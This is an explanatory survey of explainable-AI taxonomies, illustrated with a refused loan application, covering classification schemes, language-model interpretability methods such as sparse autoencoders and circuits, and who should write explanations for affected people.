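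| Group | Number of headings | A question the lender might ask about LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 9 | Does it work on a table of numbers, and how long does each explanation take? |
| Operational | 10 | What must the applicant already know to understand the output? |
| Usability | 11 | Can she act on the explanation? |
| Safety | 4 | Would two runs give her the same explanation? |
| Validation | 2 | Have researchers tested it on people or in synthetic experiments? |

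Some headings allow finer distinctions than the usual taxonomies. Sokol and Flach, for instance, put explanations of a cohort, such as all first-time borrowers, between local and global explanations. Other headings cover matters that a tree would normally leave out. Under "chronology", they say that people prefer an explanation that mentions the most recent event when several contributed equally to a decision. If a bank refuses someone a loan because she already has three, repaying any one of them might be enough, but she will find an explanation that mentions the latest one more natural.

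A fact sheet should also make clear whether it describes a method in theory or a particular program. For example, a method may let users ask follow-up questions, while the program the lender has bought only prints a fixed list of reasons. A taxonomy that classified only the method would not record this difference.

The headings can conflict. Sokol and Flach say that explanations should suggest something the person can do, but also ask how much each explanation reveals about the model. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that the smallest changes that would have been enough were either another 5,000 of income or another year in her job. If she suspects that the lender uses a weighted sum, she can work out that a year in the job counts for as much as 5,000 of income. With enough letters like this, applicants could reconstruct the formula. Sokol and Flach suggest giving a vague direction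 instead, such as "slightly more". That would protect the formula, but the applicant would not know whether a raise of 2,000 was enough.

Sokol and Flach prepared a fact sheet for LIME as an example. They report that other researchers had found LIME's explanations unstable and had criticised how well they captured a model's local behaviour. They think a list of requirements could have prevented some of these problems. This is plausible, because a heading for stability would prompt a developer to run the method twice on the same case. But developers fill in the sheets themselves, so they would still have to do the test and report an unwelcome result. Sokol and Flach partly address this by suggesting that other researchers contribute to the sheets and review them.

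Filling in all the headings takes a lot of work, since some require measurements and others require an argument or a user study. Developers can use the sheets selectively, but methods would be harder to compare if each developer answered different questions. Speith objects that with so many properties, readers lose the overview that a taxonomy normally gives them, though he acknowledges that Sokol and Flach were not directly trying to build one. The two formats seem to suit different stages of choosing a method. A lender could use a short taxonomy to narrow dozens of methods to three, then read the fact sheets for those three.

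### How much reviewing has been done

By the end of 2022, there were enough systematic reviews of explainable AI for researchers to review the reviews. *Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) began with 229 records from five databases and one that its authors added by hand. They removed 33 duplicates, 146 records after reading titles and abstracts, and 11 after checking quality, which left 40 reviews. They found another 27 by following references, but did not have time to read them in full and did not use them directly in the results.

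They used the 40 reviews to build a grid that crosses twelve categories of explanation, such as feature importance, heatmaps, counterfactuals and generated text, with seven characteristics. Most of the characteristics also appear in the conceptual approach, including scope, input data and the type of model. Each cell contains a reference if the combination appears in the reviews, an O if it is open to research, or an X if the authors consider it unfeasible. They found 14 open combinations.

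An open cell may only reflect a gap in the reviews. For example, the grid marks heatmaps for tree ensembles (models made of many decision trees) as open, but the authors found recent research on this combination while their paper was under review. A filled cell is also weak evidence, since a single reference is enough to fill it. The authors therefore advise caution about the gaps and suggest counting the research in each area.

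Which cells are unfeasible depends on definitions. The grid rules out counterfactuals for intrinsically interpretable models because, by definition, a counterfactual comes after the model predicts. Yet anyone can work out a counterfactual for the refused applicant from the written loan rule, without a separate explanation method.

The total amount of reviewing is hard to state because reviews cover many of the same papers. Schwalbe and Finzel mention an earlier survey by Vilone and Longo that covered 53 review articles, some of which may be among the 70 that Schwalbe and Finzel cover. Researchers are still adding to the total. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews ways to evaluate explanations and presents a framework for organising them.

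## Why do taxonomies disagree, and do they fit language models?

Speith checked how far taxonomies agree by looking up seven popular methods in five of the papers he reviewed. The labels conflict little for SHAP, which three of the papers put under feature importance, though each has its own name for that category. They conflict more seriously for four other methods, which appear in surveys by Angelov and colleagues, Belle and Papantonis, McDermid and colleagues, and Samek and Müller.

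| Method | Category in one taxonomy | Category in another |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | Local explanation (Belle and Papantonis) | Example-based explanation (McDermid and colleagues) |
| TCAV | Concept model (Angelov and colleagues) | Meta-explanation (Samek and Müller) |
| DeepLIFT | Feature importance, perturbation-based (McDermid and colleagues) | Leveraging structure (Samek and Müller) |
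| Integrated gradients | Feature importance, gradient-based (McDermid and colleagues) | Local perturbations (Samek and Müller) |

For the refused loan applicant, a counterfactual explanation might describe someone just like her who earns 45,000 and gets the loan. Both "local" and "example" are accurate labels for this explanation, since it concerns one decision and presents an example. Belle and Papantonis list counterfactuals as local in their overview but discuss them in their section on simplification.

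TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how strongly a user-chosen concept influences a class that the network predicts. The lender's staff might collect past applications from people they consider overstretched. TCAV would find the direction in the network's internal values that separates these applications from others, then measure how often a small step in that direction makes refusal more likely. The term "concept model" describes what such an explanation is about, while "meta-explanation" describes how it is put together, perhaps because the result summarises many individual cases.

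DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both compare an input with a reference input, such as the average applicant. DeepLIFT records how the activity of each unit in the network differs between the two, and passes these differences back through the layers to the inputs. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from the reference to the applicant and gives each input the score

(applicant's value − reference value) × average gradient along the way

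In the written loan rule, the gradient for each input is its weight. With the average applicant as the baseline, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients therefore both give −2 for income, −3 for missed payments and −1 for years in the job, the same numbers as SHAP. Yet McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT, but not integrated gradients, as perturbation-based, while Samek and Müller do the reverse. This is probably because both methods compare the input with an altered one and use the network's internals, so either label is defensible for either method.

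### Why the labels conflict

Some of the disagreement is only about names. Most readers will guess that "feature-oriented methods" and "feature relevance explanation" mean the same thing. But Speith points out that "explanation by simplification", which some authors use for surrogate models, sounds like simplifying the original model, which other methods actually do. A newcomer looking up LIME would find it under surrogate models, simplification and feature importance, and might not realise that the first two are the same category.

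Taxonomies can also use the same name for different distinctions. In Speith's review, "stage" refers to whether a method is ante-hoc or post-hoc. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* uses "stage" for whether a method needs an actual case or prediction before it can explain anything. By that definition, a global surrogate of the lender's network could belong to an early stage, even though an analyst can build it only after the network is trained.

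A more serious problem is that mixed taxonomies put answers to different questions at the same level. "Local" describes how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers, while "visual" describes its form. As the loan case shows, neither can be inferred from the other.

| | Visual | Not visual |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | A bar chart of the applicant's three attributions | A sentence telling her that another 5,000 of income would have been enough |
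| **Global** | A graph of how the score rises with income | The written rule |

If a taxonomy treated "local" and "visual" as rival branches, the bar chart would fit both and the written rule would fit neither. Adding a branch for global explanations would give the rule a place, but the bar chart would still fit two branches.

Overlap between categories would do little harm if taxonomies acknowledged it, but those that use the mixed approach often do not. Minh and colleagues do acknowledge that some methods fit several categories. Two of the papers even exclude local and visual explanations from model-specific methods, which Speith calls unfounded. A saliency map computed from a network's gradients, for example, is local, visual and model-specific.

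He accepts that taxonomies with different aims will use different categories, and he blames much of the confusion on how fast the field has grown. Different aims are a fair defence of the two labels for counterfactuals, but a less convincing one for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, because both taxonomies were meant to describe how the methods work.

### Speith's three remedies

Speith proposes a combined taxonomy, a database and a decision tree. The combined taxonomy keeps the core dimensions (stage, scope, and whether a method is model-agnostic or model-specific) and adds separate dimensions for how a method works, what it produces and the format of its output. A method may have several labels within a dimension, so LIME can be labelled both "surrogate model" and "feature relevance".

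This resolves the conflict between "local" and "visual", and it lets DeepLIFT and integrated gradients each count as both perturbing inputs and using structure. However, those last two labels then no longer distinguish the two methods from each other.

The combined taxonomy also creates a new disagreement. Speith puts both counterfactuals and TCAV under feature relevance, though none of the papers in his table put them there. He suggests subcategories to separate features that are already inputs, such as income, from concepts the user defines. But a counterfactual does not really measure relevance. The applicant would have got her loan with one more year in her job, even though years in the job has the smallest weight in the rule. Anyone who read that counterfactual as a ranking of the inputs would get the order wrong.

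Several later taxonomies resemble Speith's, but this is weak evidence that anyone adopted it, because its core dimensions were already common. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* uses stage, type and scope but not his dimensions for functioning and result. *Classifying XAI Methods to Resolve Conceptual Ambiguity* (2025) presents the same three distinctions as a unified alternative to taxonomies that typically use one or two. Speith had already found all three at the core of five earlier papers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites Speith on misleading names, then proposes its own taxonomy.

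The database would let people search, sort and compare classified methods. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *iSee*, describe a working platform that comes close to this idea. It has a library of explanation methods and a collection of past cases, most of them from published research, that record which methods suited which users. Someone designing a system describes its task, data and users, and the platform retrieves the most similar cases. If the designer wants to replace a method, the platform ranks substitutes by how closely their recorded properties match its own. It also warns the designer if a method needs more access to the model than they have.

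The ranking averages the similarity of each property, including the explanation technique. A search for a method such as integrated gradients could therefore return a different list depending on whether the library recorded it as gradient-based or perturbation-based. Someone still has to decide how to classify each method, even though a database makes the classifications easier to use.

Wijekoon and colleagues tested the part of the platform where designers enter their requirements. Six designers, three academics and three from companies, described their own systems while thinking aloud, then answered a questionnaire. The test can show whether designers find the platform usable and fit for purpose, but not whether the recommended explanations help the people who receive them.

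Speith proposes a decision tree whose questions lead users to a suitable type of method, starting with whether the system already exists. He took the idea from Arya and colleagues, but would let the same question appear on several branches and draw different trees for different fields. Similar guides already existed. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) includes a step-by-step guide for developers. In *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021), Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues offer documents for matching users' requirements to the properties of methods.

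Such guides need evidence about which methods suit which tasks, but *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) found little. Most surveys sorted methods by technique, such as gradients or attention, rather than by use, such as debugging. The lender could follow a decision tree with sensible questions and still end at a method that nobody had shown to work for explaining refused loans.

### GFGE: classifying the steps

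Zhong tries to unify methods by describing how they work step by step. His framework, GFGE, assigns each step in producing an explanation to one of five roles:

- **Data interpretation (ID)** records what the inputs mean and which of them can change.
- **Model interpretation (IM)** reads a mechanism that the model actually uses, such as a rule.
- **Output interpretation (IO)** records what the model returns for actual or altered inputs.
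- **Post-hoc analysis (PH)** covers added work such as fitting a surrogate or searching for a counterfactual.
- **Aggregation (A)** selects and words the findings for the recipient.

Zhong writes the description of a method f as

Φ(f; q, u, c) = (G, r)

where q is the question, u the audience and c the context. G is a graph whose points are the steps, each marked with its role, and whose arrows show which steps use the results of others. The record r states where each claim came from, what it assumes and how far it applies.

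Suppose the applicant asks what would have got her the loan. ID records that she cannot undo a missed payment, PH searches for other changes, IO checks that the network would approve each candidate, and A puts the answer into words. If an analyst used SHAP to choose which inputs to change, the graph would have two PH steps, one for the attributions and one for the search. A conventional taxonomy would have to classify the result as an attribution, a counterfactual or both, which would not show that the search depended on the attributions.

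The roles also separate explanations that look alike. A rule belongs to IM if it is read from the model that makes the decisions, and to PH if it comes from a surrogate tree. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients no longer switch categories, because Zhong assigns every attribution calculation to PH, even if it uses the model's internals.

Zhong calls GFGE a conceptual framework, and despite its notation, it is not a mathematical theory of explanation. Its formula gives a consistent way to record steps but provides no way to calculate whether two methods are equivalent or which is more faithful. Zhong also says that fitting a method into the framework does not show that the explanation is correct or useful.

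No one has shown that different people would assign the same roles, either. Zhong compared GFGE with two earlier frameworks on three methods that he chose for their variety, and he did all the coding himself. He proposes a better test, in which at least two people independently code unfamiliar methods using fixed rules. Until someone runs it, it remains unknown whether GFGE would produce disagreements like those in Speith's table.

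### Taxonomies for language models

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the lender gives the model a loan officer's notes on the applicant, and it writes "refuse". An analyst can still give each word in the notes an attribution, or change a phrase to see whether the decision changes. Much of the older vocabulary therefore still applies, and *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) keeps the local/global and ante-hoc/post-hoc distinctions.

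Some of the older mistakes also appear in taxonomies for language models. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) groups methods into attention-based, gradient-based attribution, feature attribution and example-based, although gradient-based attribution is a kind of feature attribution. The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes three levels of research: local explanations, global analyses and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the model's internal computations. This resembles the mistake with "local" and "visual", since a researcher can study internal computations for one output or for many.

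*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) avoids the problem by treating scope and focus as separate dimensions. An explanation focuses either on the parts of the input that influenced the output or on the internal mechanisms that produced it. Tracing how the model processed one applicant's notes would be local in scope and mechanistic in focus. Averaging word attributions over thousands of applications would be global in scope and focused on the input.

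*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) instead sorts methods by the architecture of the model they explain. Encoder-only models process each token using the words on both sides of it, decoder-only models generate text from left to right, and encoder-decoder models do both with separate parts. A lender could quickly find methods developed for its type of model, but a model-agnostic method such as SHAP would need an entry under all three architectures.

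### Sparse autoencoders, circuits and chain-of-thought text

Three newer kinds of explanation fit the standard dimensions less well. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a language model's activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces, in a more readable form. It addresses the problem that one unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. A simple version learns by minimising

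‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where h is the list of activations, ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and each fᵢ is the strength of one learned feature. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting how heavily. If training works well, most features are inactive on any given text, and people can recognise what each active one stands for. One feature might respond to mentions of late payment in the officer's notes.

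A circuit is a group of a model's components that together perform a narrow task. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, detect an earlier "A", while others attend to the token that followed it. Researchers often find such components by activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes. In the loan case, an analyst could run the model on notes that mention no missed payments, then copy some of the activations into its run on the applicant's real notes. If the decision changed to approval, the activations that were replaced would have contributed to the refusal.

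Chain-of-thought text is the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. The lender's model might write that the applicant has a steady job but two missed payments, and then refuse her.

| Dimension | Sparse autoencoder | Circuit | Chain-of-thought text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ante-hoc or post-hoc | Post-hoc | Post-hoc, though it describes part of the original model | Disputed |
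| Local or global | Learned from many texts, but usable on one | Usually one task | Local |
| Model-agnostic or model-specific | Needs the model's activations | Needs the model's internals | Needs no internals, but works only on models that generate text |
| Result | A set of learned features | A working part of the model | A text |

The last row does not fit Speith's categories of feature relevance, surrogate models and examples. A sparse autoencoder can show that a feature for late payment was active without showing that it influenced the refusal, so its output does not measure relevance on its own. The autoencoder reconstructs activations rather than the model's decisions, so it isn't a surrogate model either. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this reconstruction is only approximate, so even the features may misrepresent what the model computed.

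"Feature" also changes its meaning here. In feature attribution it usually means an input, such as income, but a sparse autoencoder's features are patterns inside the model. Authors disagree about how to classify sparse autoencoders, much as they did with TCAV. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat them as a concept-based method, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists them under mechanistic interpretability and treats concept-based work as a separate paradigm. Both labels fit, because sparse autoencoders are used to look for recognisable concepts inside the model.

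Circuits are hard to place on the local/global dimension. The "ABABA" circuit applies to many texts, so it is not local, but it explains only a small part of what the model does. Sokol and Flach's intermediate category, the cohort, comes closest, but a cohort is a group of cases, and a circuit also selects components of the model. A taxonomy would need to record both which inputs and which parts of the model an explanation covers.

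Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, merge these questions by treating mechanistic explanations as global ones. They write a mechanistic explanation as

f(x) ≈ F(φ₁(x), φ₂(x), …, φ_K(x))

where f is the language model, x is the prompt, each φ is the function of one component, and F describes how the components combine. But the formula does not specify the prompts for which the approximation must hold. If it holds only for repeated patterns such as "ABABA", the explanation is mechanistic without being global.

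Their definition of a local explanation requires a simpler function that approximates the model for inputs close to the one being explained, as LIME's weighted sum does. Yet they class chain-of-thought text as a local explanation. The text about the applicant is local in the ordinary sense, because it accompanies one decision, but it is not a function that anyone could apply to a similar applicant with one missed payment.

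The term "post-hoc" is also ambiguous when applied to chain-of-thought text. Moshkovitz and colleagues list such text among post-hoc techniques. Atakishiyev and colleagues call it "explain-then-predict" and contrast it with post-hoc explanation, in which the model predicts first. The text comes before the answer, and the model can use it when writing that answer. But the model is an opaque network that nobody designed to be understandable, so the text does not make it ante-hoc in the usual sense. A taxonomy could avoid the dispute by recording separately whether the designers built the model to be understandable and whether the explanation comes before or after the output.

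None of Speith's categories for how methods function suits chain-of-thought text either, because they describe ways of extracting information from a model, but the model generates this text. Zhong's roles handle it better because he records a generated rationale as an output and treats its claims about the model as unproven until other evidence supports them. Where the text belongs in a taxonomy is a separate question from whether it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

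### What "mechanistic" means

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. The narrow technical meaning covers research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, which requires evidence about how internal representations affect the output. The broad technical meaning covers any study of a model's internals. Some people use the term for any work from a particular research community, and others use it for the whole field of interpretability.

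Suppose an analyst finds a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active whenever an applicant's notes mention late payment. This finding is mechanistic in the broad technical sense, but it is mechanistic in the narrow sense only if the analyst also shows that the feature affects the decision, for example by suppressing it. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, the attention heads in the "ABABA" example are not enough, because they do not explain how the model recognises the repeated pattern. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also asks for explanations of the end-to-end process and requires them to be falsifiable. It uses its definition to separate mechanistic from concept-based work.

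The social meanings come from the term's history. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared publicly in a series of posts that OpenAI researchers began in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, then the main way of interpreting image classifiers. The approach was new in image recognition, but when this group turned to language models in 2021, language researchers had already spent years relating models' behaviour to particular neurons, layers and attention patterns. Many newcomers came from outside the field, often because they feared that language models could threaten humanity's existence. They shared their work mainly on blogs and forums, and established researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods.

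The label therefore came to depend partly on who had done the work. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular guide in which Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, counted activation patching as mechanistic. He credited the technique to a paper on ROME, a model-editing method, but classified ROME as non-mechanistic even though it uses the technique. As the newer community attracted students and funding, many established language researchers also adopted the label.

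A taxonomy of methods cannot use either social meaning, because either identical experiments would fall into different categories when different people ran them, or every experiment would fall into the same one. The technical meanings also need care, because adding a causal test can move a study from the broad category to the narrow one. It would be clearer to record whether a study examines the model's internals and whether anyone has tested their effect on the output. Zhong's framework already separates these, placing a circuit's internal components under model interpretation and the causal test under post-hoc analysis.

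## Should model developers or interface designers produce explanations?

Model developers build and train the model, while interface designers decide what people see when they use it. At the lender, developers would train the neural network and run methods such as SHAP on it. Designers would lay out the loan officer's screen and the refusal letter. Developers know more about the network, but designers usually know more about the letter's readers.

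### The people around a system

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett et al., 2018) identifies six roles that people can have in relation to a machine learning system, with a loan application as one example.

| Role | In the loan case | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | The lender's technical staff, or the company that sold it the system | How the system works, so that they can improve it |
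| Operators | Staff who deal with applicants | Whether they have entered the right data, and what to pass on |
| Executors | Senior staff who decide how to act on the scores | Whether the lender is making good decisions |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | Why the lender refused her, and how to change or challenge that |
| Data-subjects | Earlier borrowers whose records trained the system | How their data affects decisions about other people |
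| Examiners | Regulators and the financial ombudsman | Whether the system treats people properly, and what happened in past cases |

One person can have several roles, and people in different roles can want incompatible things. The applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but the lender may worry that she will use it to game the system. An examiner needs the lender to reproduce the explanation it gave at the time, which is difficult if the lender has since retrained the network. Tomsett and colleagues expect the system's owners to decide how much each group learns.

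Developers and designers are both creators in this scheme. They usually work for the same owner, the lender, so neither group is independent, and choosing between them does not determine how much the lender will let them reveal.

### What developers can do

Developers can inspect the network's internals. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar et al.) notes that methods that use a model's internals are grounded in what it computes, while methods that use only inputs and outputs may give less faithful approximations. If the lender bought its network from a company that returned only scores, its own staff would have to rely on the second kind.

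Developers can also replace the network with a model that people can read, which Rudin prefers to explaining a black box. And they can test whether a draft refusal letter is faithful to the network.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, argues that software developers should treat explainability as part of their job from the start, because users may reject a technically sound system that does not meet their needs. It also advises data scientists to learn qualitative methods, which are less familiar in their field, to discover those needs. Making developers responsible in this way therefore means that they take on some of a designer's work.

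### Explanations that suit their makers

Miller and colleagues argue in their 2017 paper that AI researchers mostly build explanations for themselves. They borrow the point from the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers who made the design decisions and designed for people like themselves, a problem he called the inmates running the asylum. The experts who understand a model best may be poor judges of what makes a good explanation for other people.

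Miller and colleagues examined the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI to see whether researchers were drawing on knowledge of how people explain things. The organisers had compiled the list from researchers' suggestions. Miller and colleagues set aside one of its 23 items, a survey of psychological research, and judged 17 of the others to be about explainable AI.

Five of the 17 papers cited relevant social science, 11 did not, and one cited an article that Miller and colleagues could not find. (They report four in their text but list five in their table.) Four papers evaluated their explanations with data from studies of human behaviour, and ten did not. The other three were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate.

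Of the 17 papers, four used behavioural data, including the paper that introduced LIME, but none of these four cited the relevant research. Miller and colleagues praise the LIME paper for working out through its own experiments how people judge explanations, but they doubt that every research team could do this.

They call the survey illustrative and say it is not "even close to comprehensive". Seventeen papers from one list cannot give a reliable rate for the field, and a missing citation does not show that an explanation failed its users. They also don't think every paper needs an experiment with people, and they accept substitutes, especially for methods in early development.

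*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, of which 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. Only 128 of those 253, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people.

The true rate is probably much higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", a common name for such a test. But Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would leave the rate at only 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues reported a higher rate of 11% for machine-learning conferences, but that still means most papers did not include a test on people.

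The tests that Suh and colleagues did find were often weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

### When developers write for nurses and patients

*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well developers explain things, which counts of user studies don't measure. The participants were 194 graduate students, most with experience in data science or software engineering. They had to explain a hypothetical device that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, by writing general information about the device and an explanation of a single result. The researchers assessed the general information intended for nurses and the explanations of single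 results intended for patients.

They judged that 88% of the solutions would probably make no sense to someone without machine learning expertise. In the first of two experiments, almost every explanation of an individual result highlighted parts of the eye image, often without telling the patient what the highlighting meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Only four explanations of individual results met the required US eighth-grade reading level.

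In the second experiment, the researchers graded students on whether they followed a policy that required plain language, among other things. Students complied with more of the policy, but their explanations were hardly any more suitable for patients. The students did pay more attention to how people would use the device, for example by telling patients what to do next.

A few students wrote good explanations. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described what it could do to their sight and advised them to see a specialist urgently. The medical professionals whom Nahar and colleagues consulted preferred even less detail than most of the better explanations gave. They would have left out the highlighted image, or shown the patient reference pictures of the disease at different stages. The recipient of an explanation may therefore not need to see the explanation method's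 output.

This is good evidence that developers with little training in explanation tend to explain badly to other people, but it does not show that they cannot learn. The students had no access to nurses or patients, and their lectures had mostly covered technical methods. The researchers judged the explanations themselves, without trying them on nurses or patients, and no designers attempted the same task.

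### How people explain things to each other

Miller and colleagues want the field to use research on everyday explanation. One of the main findings of that research, mentioned earlier, is that a why-question usually contains an unstated contrast. If someone asks why Mr Jones opened the window, "because he was hot" is a useful answer unless they wanted to know why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would explain either action.

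The loan applicant's question has the same ambiguity. Suppose the lender approved her last year, when she scored 7 under the written rule with the same income, one year less in her job and only one missed payment. If she is comparing this year with last year, the answer is her second missed payment. If she is comparing herself with a colleague who earns 50,000 and is otherwise identical, the answer is her income. A SHAP chart that compares her with the average applicant shows the same numbers whichever comparison she has in mind.

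People also select causes by imagining that an event had gone differently, and they tend to choose events that were unusual, under someone's control or close to the outcome. They look further back if the chain of causes leads to something abnormal or to a human action. If the applicant missed a payment because her bank cancelled a transfer by mistake, she may regard that mistake as the real cause of the refusal. The network received only the number of missed payments, so no analysis of it could uncover the bank's mistake.

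Explanation is also a kind of conversation. Miller and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which are roughly that speakers should say only what they believe, say as much as necessary and no more, stay relevant, and say it well. They think charts should follow the same principles. A chart with forty attributions gives more information than necessary, and a letter that explains how SHAP works includes information that is irrelevant to most applicants.

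Explainers should be cautious about satisfying some of the preferences described in these findings. The probability that the stated cause is true is not people's most important criterion for judging an explanation. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that they disproportionately favour simple explanations over more likely ones. Miller and colleagues suggest that simpler explanations may be more useful if the main goal is to establish trust, but applicants could then trust a letter that gave the wrong reason.

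### Starting from the user's question

Designers usually try to find out what a system's users want to know before choosing an explanation method. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 people who worked on the design of AI products at IBM (Sarah Miller, not Tim Miller, who led the workshop survey). They guided the interviews with a bank of questions that users might ask, divided into nine types. A lender could answer three of these types, about the training data, the output and the system's performance, with a written description. They matched the other six to explanation methods, as this table does for the loan.

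| Type of question | What someone might ask the lender | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | What does the network look for in general? | The overall importance of each input, or a surrogate tree |
| Why | Why did you refuse me? | Attributions for this application |
| Why not | Why didn't you approve me, as you did my neighbour? | An approved application that differs slightly from hers |
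| How to be that | What would have got me the loan? | A change that would have altered the decision |
| What if | What if I earned 3,000 more? | A graph of how the score changes with income |
| How to still be this | How far could my income fall before you refused me? | A rule that covers this application and similar ones |

The designers recalled users of every product asking why it had given a particular result, and many ranked this type of question near the top. They repeatedly put questions about performance at the bottom, especially for users with no background in AI. Several thought an accuracy figure would not help users decide what to do.

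The designers also described what users wanted the answers for. One had worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. Its users needed the reason for a delay because they might be able to solve a small problem with a phone call but could do nothing about the weather. Another designer, whose product predicted clothing sales, was dissatisfied with LIME. She could use it to answer a "why" question, such as learning that a garment would not sell because it was boot cut, but she had a "what if" question about whether a skinny cut would do better.

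The interviews also revealed gaps in the question bank. Of the 170 user questions that came up, 124 fitted the nine types. Some of the rest were specific to one product, but others suggested new types, such as questions about how the system changes over time, what a term means and what results other people have had.

These are designers' reports of what users ask, and all the designers worked for one company. Liao and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest that teams use the question bank in research with their own users. The lender could put the questions on cards and ask applicants to sort them by importance.

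Dhar and colleagues propose a framework that follows a similar order. The designer asks who needs an explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. The framework divides recipients into four groups: developers, operators, validators (such as auditors) and subjects (the people affected by the decisions). To choose what to explain, the designer considers each explanation method's scope and focus, the access it needs and the resources it takes to run. The explanation can then be numerical, visual, textual or interactive.

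In the framework's "who" question, the refused applicant is a subject with little technical knowledge who wants to understand or contest one decision. This suggests giving her a counterfactual, which she can understand without knowing anything about networks, and presenting it as a sentence rather than a chart. For an engineer investigating the same refusal, the framework might lead to attributions in a table of numbers.

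Their worked example is a model that predicts whether a patient with heart failure will return to hospital within 30 days. They choose the clinician as the recipient, SHAP as the method and a ranked bar chart as the format. They then criticise these choices because designing for the clinician leaves out the patient, and SHAP would not show whether an influential input, such as earlier hospital stays, partly reflected a patient's social and economic circumstances.

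Writing down each choice makes it easier for others to question it. But Dhar and colleagues present the example as a thought experiment and describe their matches between methods and groups as starting points. They have not shown that a team using the framework produces explanations people understand better.

### What designers cannot do alone

Designers can know what users need explained without being able to produce the explanation from the model. The designers Liao and colleagues interviewed often lacked the technical knowledge to match users' needs with what algorithms could do, so they depended on data scientists. Their teams were also reluctant to spend time on explanations near a release date.

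Computing time can also rule out a design. Dhar and colleagues note that LIME and one version of SHAP often query the model hundreds of times for each explanation. A designer might want a screen that updates the explanation as a loan officer changes the applicant's income, but a developer might know that each update would take too long.

A more serious problem is that a clear presentation can make people too confident. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared two ways of explaining why a system had labelled a review as fake. Participants found sentences clearer and more persuasive than highlighted words, which showed what had mattered but not why. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text written by a language model to visual explanations made people feel they understood the AI's decisions better and trust it more. People whose sense of understanding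 rose more also tended to report a larger rise in trust. These findings are reasons to use text, but people can feel they understand a decision when they don't.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether written explanations of a model's predictions improve judgements. They trained a model to predict a household's weekly electricity use, ran SHAP on it, and had two language models turn the results into short explanations. The same language models then acted as the readers in five experiments. In one, the language models estimated how large the prediction's error was. They were right 42% of the time with the SHAP values and the prediction model's performance figures, and 39% when they also had the written explanations. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

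Lukassen and colleagues report that the text did not improve accuracy in any of the five experiments but did raise the readers' confidence. Based on a control experiment, they attribute the higher confidence to the presence of text rather than its content. When the model received abnormal inputs, the text made readers worse at noticing that the model's predictions were unreliable. All the readers were language models, so people might respond differently.

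In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people had to decide whether to accept an AI's answers to problems. Those who knew how to solve a problem did very well with a short summary of the AI's reasoning, but those who were unsure accepted more wrong answers with the summary than with any other kind of explanation tested. A loan applicant is more like the unsure group, because she can't check a prediction that she will default. Dhar and colleagues warn that polished text can undermine accountability when a company uses it to justify refusing a loan.

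### Access to people

People may not want even a good written explanation. For *Explainable AI: roles and stakeholders, desirements and challenges*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. Many preferred to try a system under different conditions and form their own understanding, so users might produce explanations themselves.

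When participants did want information, they asked about the data more often than about the system's inner workings. They wanted to know what data the developers had trained the system on, whether it was biased and whether it resembled the cases the system would face in use. They also wanted to see where the system failed. Some needed to understand the system well enough to explain it to someone else, such as a commander who would act on its output.

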